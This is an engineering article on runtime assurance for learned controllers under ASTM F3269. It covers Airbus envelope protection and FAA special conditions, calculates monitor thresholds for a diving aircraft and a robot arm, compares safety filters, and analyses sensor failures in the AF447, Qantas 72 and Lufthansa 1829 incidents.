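The protections depend on measurements of speed, angle of attack and motion from three units, which Airbus calls air data and inertial reference units. The flight-control computers compare the units to find a faulty one. When too few remain for a useful comparison, the computers switch to a simpler control law and alert the crew. The table simplifies this scheme, whose details vary by aircraft.

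| Law | Data available | What pulling the stick commands | Protection against a stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Independent sources that agree | Load factor | Hard limit on angle of attack |
| Alternate | Too few sources for full comparison | Load factor | Warning only |
| Direct | No usable air data and inertial units | Elevator movement | Warning only |

The simpler laws depend less on the sensors. Direct law needs little more than the stick position and the slat and flap settings, and it makes the aircraft handle much like a conventional one.

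Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, lost some of its protections at cruising altitude. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's accident investigators, the BEA, found that ice crystals had blocked the pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed, and made the speed readings unreliable, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary. The flight-control system reacted as designed by rejecting the air data, disconnecting the autopilot and automatic thrust, and switching to a control law with fewer protections.

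ATC Network's *Initial accident investigation report on the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447* reports that the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, while the captain was resting. The aircraft began to roll right, and the pilot flying moved his stick to the left and pulled the nose up. The stall warning sounded twice. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. At 2:10:16 the other pilot said that they had lost the speeds, then called out "alternate law". The aircraft climbed, stalled and hit the Atlantic less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

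In normal law, the angle-of-attack limit should have stopped the pilot's nose-up commands from stalling the wing, but in alternate law he had only a warning. The computers had still worked as intended, because they had detected that their data were bad. Keeping the protections on would have created a different danger, since a limiter acting on a false reading can push the nose down unnecessarily.

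The handover was hazardous because the system removed the crew's usual protection just as it left them to fly by hand, at altitude and without reliable speeds. Airbus's current advice shows how awkward this change is for a pilot, since an iced-up probe can reverse the right response to the same emergency. In normal law, the pilot may pull fully back in an emergency. If a stall warning sounds, the pilot must immediately start the stall recovery, which begins by lowering the nose, because the aircraft may have dropped into an unprotected law.

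F3269 requires a designer to detect and handle failures of the certified parts. On Flight 447, the aircraft detected the failure and handled it by telling the crew. If a learned controller were in command, the same failure would leave an unproven network flying with no guard, and perhaps with nobody aboard to take over. Such a failure is easier to handle on the packing arm. If its safety controller loses the sensor that measures the distance to the worker, it can command a protective stop and wait for a technician.

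### Approval through special conditions

The FAA wrote its rules for transport aeroplanes, known as Part 25, on the assumption that a pilot could stall or overload the aircraft. When a design has a novel feature that the rules don't adequately address, the FAA writes special conditions, which are extra rules that one model of aircraft must meet to be certified. These must provide a level of safety equivalent to the existing rules. The FAA normally publishes a draft for comment first.

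The FAA proposed the A380's special conditions in April 2005 and made them effective in March 2006. Five of the fifteen covered envelope protection. Several of them restrict the guard:

- Each protection must begin smoothly and must not stop the pilot from changing the flight path, speed or attitude as needed.
- The attitude limits must let the pilot bank to at least 65° and reach any pitch attitude an emergency manoeuvre needs.
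- A failure, including a failed sensor, must not tighten a limit so far that the pilot can no longer manoeuvre safely.
- If the aircraft ends up outside its limits anyway, the protections must not hinder the recovery.
- When several protections act at once, they must not work against one another.

The FAA left the recovery rule out of its draft by mistake and restored it after Boeing, the only commenter, pointed out the omission. F3269 would benefit from rules like the first two. It only recommends limiting false alarms, whereas an A380 whose protections interfered with normal flying would have failed certification.

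Airbus wanted a smaller speed margin in return for the speed protection, and the two manufacturers also disagreed about how reliable that protection had to be. Under the A380 conditions, it must fail less than once per 100,000 flight hours. The FAA allows up to one failure per 1,000 hours if the system announces its failures, the flight manual tells pilots to slow down to restore the margin, and the aircraft never departs with the protection broken. Boeing asked for the stricter limit in all cases, as the FAA had required for the 777. The FAA refused because Boeing had not presented such announcements for the 777. The limit is therefore 100 times looser for announced failures, which seems reasonable when the crew can respond safely. A robot maker could make the same argument for a speed monitor whose failure always stops the arm.

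Regulators have kept issuing special conditions for protections that were no longer new to the industry. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2017) for load-factor limiting on Embraer's ERJ 190-300 appeared on 4 August 2017, and its *Special Conditions* (2017) for the same model's stall protection followed ten days later. EASA, the European regulator, set a similar condition on load-factor limiting for the Airbus A350. That condition let other protections restrict how hard the pilot could push the nose down, provided that the pilot could readily reach 0 g from level flight or change the flight path by 5° per second.

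The latest case is Embraer's automatic take-off system for the E195-E2 airliner. It raises the nose and controls pitch and bank in the initial climb, while the pilots keep the aircraft straight on the runway. Embraer applied for approval in 2021. Daleo (2026), in *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System*, reports that the existing rules assume a person is flying and allow for variations in pilots' technique. On 27 October 2026 the FAA proposed special conditions based instead on sensor errors and system tolerances. According to AVweb's *FAA Sets Rules for Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System*, these errors and tolerances may lengthen the take-off by no more than 1% with both engines running, and may not extend it beyond the published distance after an engine failure.

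Brazil's regulator, ANAC, moved faster than the FAA. It introduced its own condition on 21 September 2026, according to UA.News' *Brazil certifies automatic takeoff system for Embraer E195-E2* (2026), and Embraer announced Brazilian certification on 30 November. The FAA's comment period had closed three days earlier, and AVweb's *Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System Earns Brazilian Certification* mentions no FAA approval.

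The take-off system yields to the pilot, whereas envelope protection limits what the pilot can do. If the pilot tries to raise the nose manually, the system disengages. It also returns control to the pilot after a single failure, according to FlightGlobal's *Embraer underlines safety aspects of automatic rotation and take-off system*. The FAA's proposal replaces an assumption about human technique with a limit on the machine's errors. Special conditions fill gaps in the rules and leave the other rules in force, so the system must still meet software assurance requirements. For the A380's stall protection, the FAA explicitly required acceptable reliability under its ordinary guidance on system safety.

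Special conditions already cover neural networks in a modest role. In December 2025 ANAC announced one for an Embraer system that warns pilots when the aircraft may not stop within the runway. The system uses small frozen networks and cannot move the controls. In June 2026 the FAA proposed broader changes to Part 25. *FAA proposes Part 25 certification updates* quotes the agency's aim of better addressing new technologies and explains that special conditions can require extra data and analysis before an applicant knows which rules apply. A developer of a learned flight controller would face the same uncertainty, with fewer earlier cases to draw on.

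### How envelope protection differs from F3269

Traverse and colleagues report that Airbus developed its certified flight-control software to level A and added dissimilar computers as a further precaution. The software guards against the pilot, whom an authority has licensed and an airline has trained. Envelope protection therefore shows that authorities will let a certified layer overrule whoever is in command, but it doesn't show that they will let uncertified software fly behind a monitor.

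In *(Careful) Disruption for Safety*, Traverse (2026) describes the A320's limit on pilots' authority and its use of software for critical functions as the aircraft's two disruptive features. Airbus prepared for both by flying early versions with pilots, on Concorde in 1978 and on an A300 in 1983 and 1985. For artificial intelligence in the cockpit, Traverse, an engineer who helped build the best-known protections, suggests level C for an adviser and level B for a virtual co-pilot or an emergency rescuer, each with a question mark.

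The mechanisms also differ. F3269's switch takes control away from the complex function, while envelope protection limits the command and leaves its source in place. Traverse and colleagues describe it as adding protection orders to the pilot's orders. A pilot at the bank limit can still pull, push and roll back, and nobody has to decide when to return control to him. Mathematical safety filters apply the same idea to other machines.

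Limiting is smoother than switching, but it lets through any bad command that stays inside the limits. A faulty controller that alternated between commanding 2.4 g and −0.9 g would stay within them and still injure people in the cabin. A monitor that could recognise the pattern might switch the controller off, while a limiter would keep letting the commands through. Airbus can accept this because trained pilots don't fly that way. The software also doesn't have to keep the aircraft clear of mountains and other traffic by itself, since the pilot does that with the help of separate warning systems.

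A neural network that replaced the pilot and sent its demands to a certified normal law could not stall the aircraft while the sensors worked. That guarantee is substantial, but an authority would still need evidence that the network could navigate, avoid traffic and land, which envelope protection does not provide. The network might also reach the limits far more often than a pilot does, which would matter because Part 25 and the special conditions are based on the assumption that crews rarely need the protection.

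### Holding at the limit or stopping

A robot's certified speed and position limits resemble envelope protection in that they apply whatever program is running, but they usually stop the machine when it reaches a limit. Suppose the packing arm may move at no more than 250 millimetres a second while the worker is near, and the policy commands 400. The safety controller would stop the arm, whereas an Airbus-style limiter would reduce the command to 250 and let the arm keep packing.

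An aircraft needs a limiter rather than an emergency stop because its wings need speed to hold it up. A robot arm bolted to a bench can usually halt safely, and stopping requires much less of the certified part, which only has to compare a measurement with a threshold and cut the power or apply the brakes. A limiter has to calculate a safe command at every cycle, using a sound model of the machine.

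That calculation can go wrong even for a simple speed limit. Multiplying the speed of all six joints by 250/400 slows the gripper and keeps it on its planned path. Capping only the fastest joint would take the gripper off that path and might swing it toward the worker. Position limits are harder still, because an arm that slides along the boundary makes a movement that neither the policy nor a programmer chose.

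Robot makers can combine an ordinary, uncertified limiter, which scales the policy's demands to slightly below the limit, with a certified monitor that stops the arm if the limiter fails. The safety case then depends only on the stop, and the limiter prevents interruptions to production. Airbus could not do this for stall protection because an aircraft has no safe stop to fall back on, so the limiter itself had to reach level A.

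## Setting the point at which the monitor takes over

Recovery takes time, so the monitor has to trigger it before the aircraft reaches its safe limits. F3269 therefore places the trigger threshold inside the predefined bounds. ASTM calls the space inside the threshold the nominal region and the space between the threshold and the bounds the recovery region. The recovery region has to be wide enough for the recovery to finish inside it, but any extra width reduces the space in which the complex function can operate.

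### The four scenarios

F3269 describes four ways in which events can unfold. Each starts in the nominal region with the complex function in control.

| Scenario | What happens | Who has control at the end | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | The system stays within the threshold | Complex function | Safe |
| b | The system crosses the threshold and the recovery brings it back | Complex function | Safe |
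| c | The system crosses the threshold and the recovery keeps it within the bounds, but control cannot go back to the complex function | Recovery function | Safe |
| d | The system crosses the threshold and the recovery fails to keep it within the bounds | Recovery function | Failure |

Suppose the learned controller steers the cargo drone toward the edge of the permitted area. If the recovery function turns the drone around and the controller then resumes the route, that is scenario b. If a strong wind carries the drone over the edge while it is turning, that is scenario d. In scenario d the RTA system has failed, even though the learned controller caused the trouble, because the system is meant to contain such trouble.

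Scenario c counts as safe operation, but it suits some machines better than others. The packing arm can stay in a protective stop for as long as the worker stands too close. A drone circling near the boundary will run out of battery, so its designer needs another recovery, such as landing, for when it can't keep circling.

A system can also pass through the whole recovery region in a single time step. A drone flying at 20 m/s moves 2 metres between checks if the monitor checks its position ten times a second. A recovery region 1 metre wide would be too narrow, because the drone could be inside the threshold at one check and outside the bounds at the next.

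F3269 allows both limits to change during operation. For example, the edge of the permitted area may stay fixed while the threshold moves inward as the drone speeds up. According to the standard, moving limits may be imprecise and may need an added safety margin. It also lists the steps that the recovery must have time for: detecting that the system has crossed the threshold, choosing a recovery function, starting it, switching to it, carrying out the manoeuvre and, where possible, returning to the nominal region.

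### How late an aircraft can pull up

Suppose a learned controller has put an aircraft into a 30-degree dive toward flat ground at a speed v of 250 m/s. The aircraft recovers by pulling up at a load factor n of 5 (5 g), which it reaches a time t of 1.5 seconds after crossing the threshold.

During the delay the aircraft keeps descending and loses v × t × sin 30° = 250 × 1.5 × 0.5 ≈ 188 metres. It then pulls up along a circular arc, with its wings producing lift equal to five times its weight. One-fifth of that lift supports the weight and the rest curves the path upward, so the radius of the arc is R = v²/((n − 1)g) = 250²/(4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,593 metres. The aircraft loses another R(1 − cos 30°) ≈ 213 metres as it levels out from the 30-degree dive.

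The total is about 400 metres, so the monitor must act at or above that height. The formula overstates the loss in the pull-up by about 3 metres, because less than one full g works against the pull while the aircraft is still diving. It also assumes constant speed and level wings. An aircraft that starts upside down has to roll first, which lengthens the delay.

The threshold changes a great deal with the dive:

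| Speed | Dive angle | Height lost in the delay | Height lost in the pull-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m/s | 10° | 65 m | 24 m | 89 m |
| 250 m/s | 30° | 188 m | 213 m | 401 m |
| 250 m/s | 60° | 325 m | 796 m | 1,121 m |
| 150 m/s | 30° | 113 m | 77 m | 189 m |

A fixed threshold of 400 metres would interrupt a shallow descent far too early and would not save an aircraft in a 60-degree dive, so the monitor has to continually recalculate the takeover height from the current speed and descent angle.

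The delay matters about as much as the strength of the pull. Halving the delay to 0.75 seconds saves 94 metres. Raising the pull from 5 g to 9 g saves 107 metres, but a pilot on board might lose consciousness. The delay's large effect is a good reason for F3269's rule that the designer must measure every delay from sensor input to completed recovery.

The calculation assumes that the complex function keeps the dive at 30 degrees during the delay. A faulty controller could push the nose down further. If it held −1 g for the whole 1.5 seconds, the dive would steepen to about 36 degrees and the recovery would need roughly 510 metres. A threshold of 400 metres would then be too low, even if the recovery worked as designed. The designer can raise the threshold by 110 metres or shorten the time in which the controller can do harm, for example by having the monitor check each command before the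 aircraft responds to it.

### How far a robot must stay from a worker

The same reasoning gives the distance at which a robot has to begin a protective stop. This is the protective separation distance in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share space with people. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, report that the 2025 edition of the robot safety standard ISO 10218-2 incorporates the specification's formulas in its Annex L. The annex is normative, so a company must apply it to claim compliance.

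*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) defines the terms, which add up to

D = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

Here v_h is the worker's speed toward the robot, v_r is the robot's speed toward the worker, T_r is the reaction time and T_s is the stopping time. Suppose the packing arm moves at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop, and the worker walks toward it at 1.6 m/s.

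| Part of the formula | What it covers | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v_h(T_r + T_s) | The worker's movement while the arm reacts and stops | 0.64 m |
| v_r T_r | The arm's movement before it starts to brake | 0.10 m |
| S_s | The arm's movement while it brakes | 0.15 m |
| C + Z_d + Z_r | How far a body part can intrude before a sensor detects it, and errors in the measured positions of worker and arm | 0.20 m |
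| D | Total | 1.09 m |

The worker's assumed speed has the largest effect on the distance. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites 1.6 m/s for a walking body and 2 m/s for a reaching hand, from ISO 13855, the standard for positioning protective equipment. At 2 m/s, the packing arm needs 1.25 metres. The *Distributed Virtual Model Control* experiments used only 0.8 m/s because the workspace was small. That is half the walking speed, so it halves the worker's part of the distance. If a worker ran at 3 m/s, the arm would need 1.65 metres.

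The packing worker stands within a metre of the arm for much of the shift, so an arm that stopped at 1.09 metres would get little done. It can keep moving if it slows down as he comes closer. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) turns the formula around to obtain the greatest safe speed at the current distance. If the arm brakes at a constant rate a and C now stands for all the margins together, the result is

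v_max = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(D − C)) − aT_r − v_h.

With the packing arm's values, which imply braking at 3.33 m/s², the speeds are:

| Distance to the worker | Greatest safe speed of the arm |
|---|---|
| 1.09 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 0.70 m | 0.52 m/s |
| 0.51 m | 0.25 m/s |
| 0.36 m | 0 |

Robot cells often use a simpler rule. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a laser scanner with an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot runs at its normal speed while the warning field is empty, slows linearly as the operator approaches, and stops when the operator enters the protective field. If the edges of the two fields were at 1.09 and 0.36 metres, this rule would allow 0.47 m/s at 0.7 metres, slightly less than the formula does, so it is on the safe side here. It also gives the certified part less to calculate.

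Neither rule lets the worker reach into a box while the arm is moving beside his hand. ISO/TS 15066 has another method for that, power and force limiting, which allows contact as long as the energy transferred to the body stays below a limit. This method would not make a box cutter safe, because a blade needs very little energy to cut.

The arm calculation resembles the aircraft one, except that it also has to allow for the worker's movement. All 400 metres in the aircraft example cover the aircraft's own motion, which engineers can predict from physics. More than half of the arm's 1.09 metres covers what a person might do in the next 0.4 seconds. If he stands still, 0.45 metres is enough. Most of the arm's protective stops will therefore prove unnecessary, because he usually doesn't step toward the arm. The formula also ensures only that the arm will be stationary when he reaches it, so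 he can still walk into it.

The calculation is harder for a robot that walks. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing policy and on where it is in its stride, so the designer has to use the longest stopping time measured. The robot may also be walking toward the person, in which case their speeds add.

### Finding the safe region for harder cases

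The pull-up and the protective stop have short formulas because each recovery is a simple movement. The designer of a more complicated machine still needs to know the states from which the recovery will succeed. Hobbs and colleagues call these states the safe set and distinguish them from the constraint set, which contains every state that currently breaks no rule. Suppose an aircraft must stay at least 30 metres from the one it is following. At 31 metres it is in the constraint set, but if it is closing too fast to turn away, it is outside the safe set and a collision is inevitable. The trigger threshold therefore has to follow the edge of the safe set.

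Engineers can calculate the set in advance with a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that always falls while the recovery function is in control. A system that starts below a given level of this quantity therefore stays below it. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a weight on a damped spring, whose position and velocity must each stay between −1 and 1. Their function gives an ellipse that covers about 69% of the permitted square. Some of the remaining 31% is also safe, so a monitor based on the ellipse would intervene there unnecessarily.

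Reachability analysis calculates every state the system could reach within a given time, allowing for uncertain measurements or wind. Working backward from the unsafe states, it finds the states from which the recovery cannot avoid them. These calculations are accurate for small systems but quickly become too large as the number of variables grows.

The remaining approach does most of its computation while the machine is running. In every control cycle, the monitor simulates the recovery from the state that the next command would produce. It accepts the command if the simulated recovery stays within the limits and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill or a holding circle. This works well in changing surroundings because the monitor only has to update the simulation. However, the prediction gets less accurate the further ahead it goes, and a simulation that checks the path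 at separate points can miss a brief violation between them.

Because the monitor checks each recovery before relying on it, the software that proposes recoveries doesn't need to be trustworthy. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) uses this idea so that a failed recovery controller does not endanger the system. As Hobbs and colleagues explain, if a new proposal is unsafe, the system follows the last one that passed the check. The designer has to certify the checker and its model of the machine instead of the recovery software.

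The popular method of simulating the untrusted controller and switching when the simulation predicts a crash does not guarantee safety, because the recovery controller may take over too late to prevent the crash. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) prove this with a three-state example in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*. The diving aircraft descends at 125 m/s in a 30-degree dive, so a monitor that looks 2 seconds ahead would predict the crash at 250 metres, when the pull-up needs 400. Looking 3.2 seconds ahead would be just enough in that dive, but a 60-degree dive needs 5.2 seconds.

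Switching at the edge of the recoverable set, the states from which recovery is sure to work, is safe but can be more restrictive than necessary. It prevents the untrusted controller from leaving the set even when that controller could have returned unharmed.

Miller and colleagues measured the waste in simulations in which one vehicle follows another closely. They compared a monitor that simulates ahead, a monitor that calculates reachable sets, and a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error for a score) to decide when to switch. The ranges below cover three starting positions for each task.

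| Task | Monitor | Time with the untrusted controller in command | Time per decision | Starts that led to a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following a car | Simulation | 66–70% | 1 ms | 2 of 3 |
| | Reachable sets | 12–19% | 5–11 ms | 1 of 3 |
| | Learned switch | 54–72% | 4 ms | 0 of 3 |
| Vehicle turning near an obstacle | Simulation | 51–52% | 27–28 ms | 0 of 3 |
| | Reachable sets | 76–78% | 92–97 ms | 0 of 3 |
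| | Learned switch | 49–54% | 3–4 ms | 0 of 3 |
| Aircraft among buildings | Simulation | 66% | 361–375 ms | 0 of 3 |
| | Reachable sets | 65–66% | 178–193 ms | 0 of 3 |
| | Learned switch | 86–89% | 3–4 ms | 0 of 3 |

In the car task, the cautious monitor took control away from the untrusted controller more than 80% of the time, while the learned switch safely let it drive more than half the time. The reachable-set monitor's one violation is odd because it used the recoverable set in this task, which should guarantee safety as long as the vehicle starts inside the set. The altered starting position may have put the vehicle outside.

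The monitor's computing time adds to the delay that the threshold must cover. In a task with four following aircraft, the reachable-set monitor took 876 milliseconds for each decision. An aircraft in the 30-degree dive would lose another 110 metres of altitude in that time.

The learned switch looks best in most of these tasks, but it would be a poor choice for a certified monitor because it is a neural network, which brings back the problem that RTA is meant to avoid. The paper proves that the best possible switch under its scoring scheme is safe whenever a safe switch exists, but training does not ensure that the network finds it. The switch had no violations in 100 randomised runs of each task, which supports a failure rate of at most about 3% per task at 95% confidence. Its results are more useful as an estimate of how much performance a cautious threshold sacrifices.

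### Correcting the command instead of replacing it

Like Airbus's envelope protection, a safety filter changes the complex function's command as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function, written h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter lets h fall no faster than a rate proportional to its current value, so h never drops below zero.

Suppose the packing arm moves at speed v toward a fixed post at distance d and can brake at rate a. It can stop in time if v²/2a is no greater than d, so h = 2ad − v² is a suitable function. If the policy asks for an acceleration u, h changes at the rate −2v(a + u). The filter requires this rate to be at least −γh, where γ is a number the designer chooses, which gives

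u ≤ γh/(2v) − a.

With v = 1 m/s, a = 3.33 m/s² and γ = 2 per second, the limit tightens as the arm approaches:

| Distance to the post | Greatest acceleration the filter allows |
|---|---|
| 1.00 m | +2.3 m/s² |
| 0.60 m | −0.3 m/s² |
| 0.30 m | −2.3 m/s² |
| 0.15 m | −3.3 m/s² (full braking) |

At the same speed, a switching monitor with no delay would do nothing until 0.15 metres and then brake fully. The filter intervenes earlier and more gently. A larger γ makes the filter behave more like the switching monitor. With γ = 10, the policy could still accelerate at 0.3 metres.

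For one motor, the filter passes on the lower of the request and the limit. For six joints, it solves a small optimisation problem at each cycle to find the permitted command closest to the requested one. The function h usually has to include speed as well as position. Acceleration has no immediate effect on how fast the distance shrinks, so the filter cannot enforce a rule about distance alone by adjusting the acceleration.

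A single filter can enforce several limits together. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated small satellite whose filter enforced limits on communication, temperature, power supply, turning speed and other quantities. The filter doesn't have to choose between monitors when one command can satisfy every limit. If no such command exists, it may break lower-priority limits at a very large penalty in the optimisation, but at least one limit has to stay absolute. The designer still has to rank the hazards, as with an arbitrator in F3269, but the ranking matters only when the limits conflict.

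How well a robot arm does its job depends partly on what its safety filter adjusts. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* that ordinary separation monitoring halts robots needlessly because it assumes that a person moves at constant speed. Their filter also uses the person's acceleration to predict the smallest distance between person and robot during a worst-case stop. Of the two versions they compared, the one that mainly adjusted the robot's speed and kept it near its path had a 63% lower mean trajectory error and avoided the other's excessive evasive movements.

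The extra calculation can be too slow for real-time use. In a simulation with a time step of 0.01 seconds, the solver in *Enforcing Safety at Runtime for Systems with Disturbances* (2020) took an average of 0.54 seconds per step, 54 times the time available. The experiment used a general-purpose optimisation tool in MATLAB, so a purpose-built solver would surely be faster. A certifier would want to know the longest time it could ever take, because a solver that is fast enough on average could still be late on a critical cycle.

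A system with a filter still needs a recovery function. Hobbs and colleagues advise keeping a backup controller for when the optimisation finds no solution. They believe the 2021 edition of F3269 could allow filters, though its requirements still describe a switch that passes on the output of exactly one source. A designer could probably present the filter as a recovery function that receives the learned controller's command through the input manager, but an authority would have to accept that reading.

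In *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) describe switching as simple and quick to compute, and filtering as smoother and less disruptive to the main controller. Switching seems the better choice for a first certified product because an inspector can understand it more easily.

### False alarms and rapid switching

An early threshold protects against errors in the calculation but also causes unnecessary interventions. During development of the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. They would then lose its protection in real emergencies too. The developers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, not interfere, and prevent collisions.

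Hobbs and colleagues describe how the developers used a 1995 study to find out what pilots would tolerate. Pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers measured each recovery by its "time available", the seconds left before even an immediate recovery would scrape the ground. They chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds, reasoning that an automatic recovery that started with less time left would not be a nuisance because an alert pilot would already have acted.

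This criterion sets an upper limit on the threshold, and the height the aircraft needs to recover sets the lower one. The aircraft in the 30-degree dive needs 400 metres to recover and descends another 188 metres in 1.5 seconds, so a monitor that triggers between 400 and about 590 metres saves the aircraft without annoying the pilot. All the margin for sensor error, uneven ground and a misbehaving controller has to fit into those 188 metres. The 110 metres needed for a controller that pushes the nose down would use more than half of them.

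The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how much harm an interruption does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the fighter with a lift, whose doors should reopen whenever somebody might be in the way, because passengers can take the stairs. The packing arm is closer to the lift, since a needless stop wastes a few seconds and a missed one may injure the worker. But the lost seconds add up, and a factory under pressure to meet its targets has a reason to shrink the safety margins.

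Designers can compare monitors by how long the recovery stays in control, how sharply it changes the command, and how large an area they leave to the main controller. These measures mean little unless the monitors guard the same controller, because a worse controller triggers more recoveries.

The monitor can also switch control back and forth rapidly, which is called chattering, if the learned controller keeps steering the drone toward the boundary. The recovery function pushes the drone back just inside the threshold, the monitor returns control, and the learned controller steers out again. With a monitor that decides ten times a second, the commands could reverse several times each second. This wears out the actuators, disturbs other equipment and makes the ride unpleasant. F3269's scenario b is prone to chattering because it uses the same threshold for taking control away and for giving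 it back.

One remedy is to set a stricter condition for returning control. The packing arm could stop when the worker comes within 1.09 metres and restart only when he is more than 1.3 metres away, so that his small movements don't repeatedly stop and restart it. Another remedy is a latch, which keeps the recovery running until the machine meets a release condition. The F-16 system holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground. Other systems wait for a human to investigate and reset them.

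Dunlap and colleagues combine these approaches in stages. Their first safety layer can hand control back and forth freely. If that layer is not enough or a fault undermines it, a second layer switches to the backup controller and keeps it in control until the system meets a set condition. A last layer acts immediately to prevent the loss of the spacecraft. The packing arm could use a similar scheme, with a filter that slows it near the worker, a protective stop that releases when he steps back, and, after too many protective stops in an hour, a stop that a supervisor must reset.

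## What the monitor must measure, and what happens when sensors are wrong

A trigger threshold works only if the monitor has the right measurements. In the 30-degree dive at 250 m/s, the monitor has to start the pull-up at about 400 metres. If a faulty sensor gave the dive angle as 25 degrees, the same formula would put the threshold at 308 metres. The aircraft would then hit the ground even though the monitor, the switch and the recovery function had all worked as designed.

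F3269 calls for designers to give the monitor the minimum set of data it needs. A short list is easier to check, but it leaves the monitor with fewer alternatives when one item is wrong.

| Monitor | What it has to measure |
|---|---|
| Drone near the edge of its area | Position, speed and direction of flight |
| Diving aircraft | Height above the ground, speed and dive angle |
| Airbus stall protection | Angle of attack and Mach number (speed relative to sound), because the permitted angle falls as Mach number rises |
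| Packing arm | Angle and speed of each joint, and distance to the worker |

### The input manager's two jobs

Under F3269, data is "assured" when there is enough evidence that it meets an acceptable level of rigour. The input manager checks unassured data before passing it on.

Data conditioning catches values that are malformed or out of range. In one of ASTM's examples, an electronic compass sends its heading as a 32-bit whole number, a format that can hold values above four billion, though a heading lies between 0 and 360 degrees. If the compass sends 417, the input manager can drop the value, mark it as out of range or trim it to the nearest permitted value. Trimming seems the riskiest option because it would turn 417 into 360, an unmeasured value that looks like a normal heading of due north.

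Dynamic consistency checking compares independently measured quantities using a known model of how they behave. At 20 m/s, the cargo drone should move about 2 metres between checks a tenth of a second apart. If its motion sensors show that speed but the satellite receiver reports a jump of 60 metres, at least one instrument is wrong. The speed has to come from an instrument other than the receiver, since a receiver picking up a false signal could report a position and a speed that agree with each other.

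ASTM defines consistency checking this way, but its examples, the compass range check and tests for damaged messages, are forms of conditioning. A developer who followed the examples might never check a measurement against physics, so the definition is the better guide. ASTM requires the input manager to check all data for consistency, including data that arrives already assured.

The input manager may also combine several cheap sensors into a better estimate, or take a vote among redundant sensors. It passes on accuracy and delay figures with each value, and the designer can use these to widen the safety margin when the data get worse.

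Airliners had software doing the input manager's work long before F3269, and their accidents show how such checks can fail.

### Qantas Flight 72: one faulty unit out of three

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's transport accident investigators, traces the accident to one of the aircraft's three air data and inertial reference units. The unit began to send intermittent wrong values, or spikes, and the autopilot disconnected. Two minutes later the flight-control computers pushed the nose down to a maximum of about 8.4 degrees below the horizon.

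The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

The computers had two healthy units to compare with the faulty one. They normally averaged the angles of attack from units 1 and 2. If either angle differed greatly from the other two, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds instead. This worked for isolated spikes but not for spikes 1.2 seconds apart, presumably because the second arrived just as the stored value expired.

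The faulty unit had probably attached the label of one quantity to the value of another, and it marked the resulting air data as valid. Checking the angle of attack against the measured load could have helped, because a real jump in angle of attack changes the lift at once, and the accelerometers in the two healthy units should have registered it. A spike with no change in load is more likely to be a sensor fault than a sudden approach to a stall.

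Airbus had reviewed, analysed and simulated the design in the early 1990s without finding the flaw. The ATSB knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. It judged the effect to be hazardous rather than catastrophic, and the limit for a hazardous failure is 10⁻⁷ per hour. The failure rate was therefore within the limit, even though the one known case injured more than a third of the people on board.

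Airbus first gave crews a procedure for this fault and then redesigned the algorithm. The ATSB (2011) records that wrong data from any single unit can no longer affect the new algorithm. The investigators never established what triggered the fault in the unit, so the unit's manufacturer could only improve the self-test that should detect a recurrence.

### Lufthansa Flight 1829: two frozen vanes outvote a working one

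An Airbus measures angle of attack with three movable vanes that line up with the airflow. On 5 November 2014 a Lufthansa A321 left Bilbao in the rain with 109 people on board. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigator, two of the vanes froze in place eight minutes after take-off, at about 19,500 feet. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* attributes the jam to water freezing under part of the vane. The aircraft kept climbing towards 31,000 feet while the two vanes still indicated about 4.5 degrees.

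That angle was harmless at low speed, but stall protection starts at a smaller angle as the Mach number rises. By Mach 0.675 the threshold was 4.2 degrees. While the autopilot is on, the protection waits until the measured angle exceeds the threshold by one degree, so it did not activate at first. Then the co-pilot noticed something odd on his speed display and disconnected the autopilot. This removed the extra degree, and the computers pushed the nose down.

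The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back. The nose still dropped from 4.5 degrees above the horizon to 3.5 degrees below it, and the aircraft descended at 4,000 feet a minute. The captain took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at 27,000 feet. To stay level, he had to keep the stick more than halfway back.

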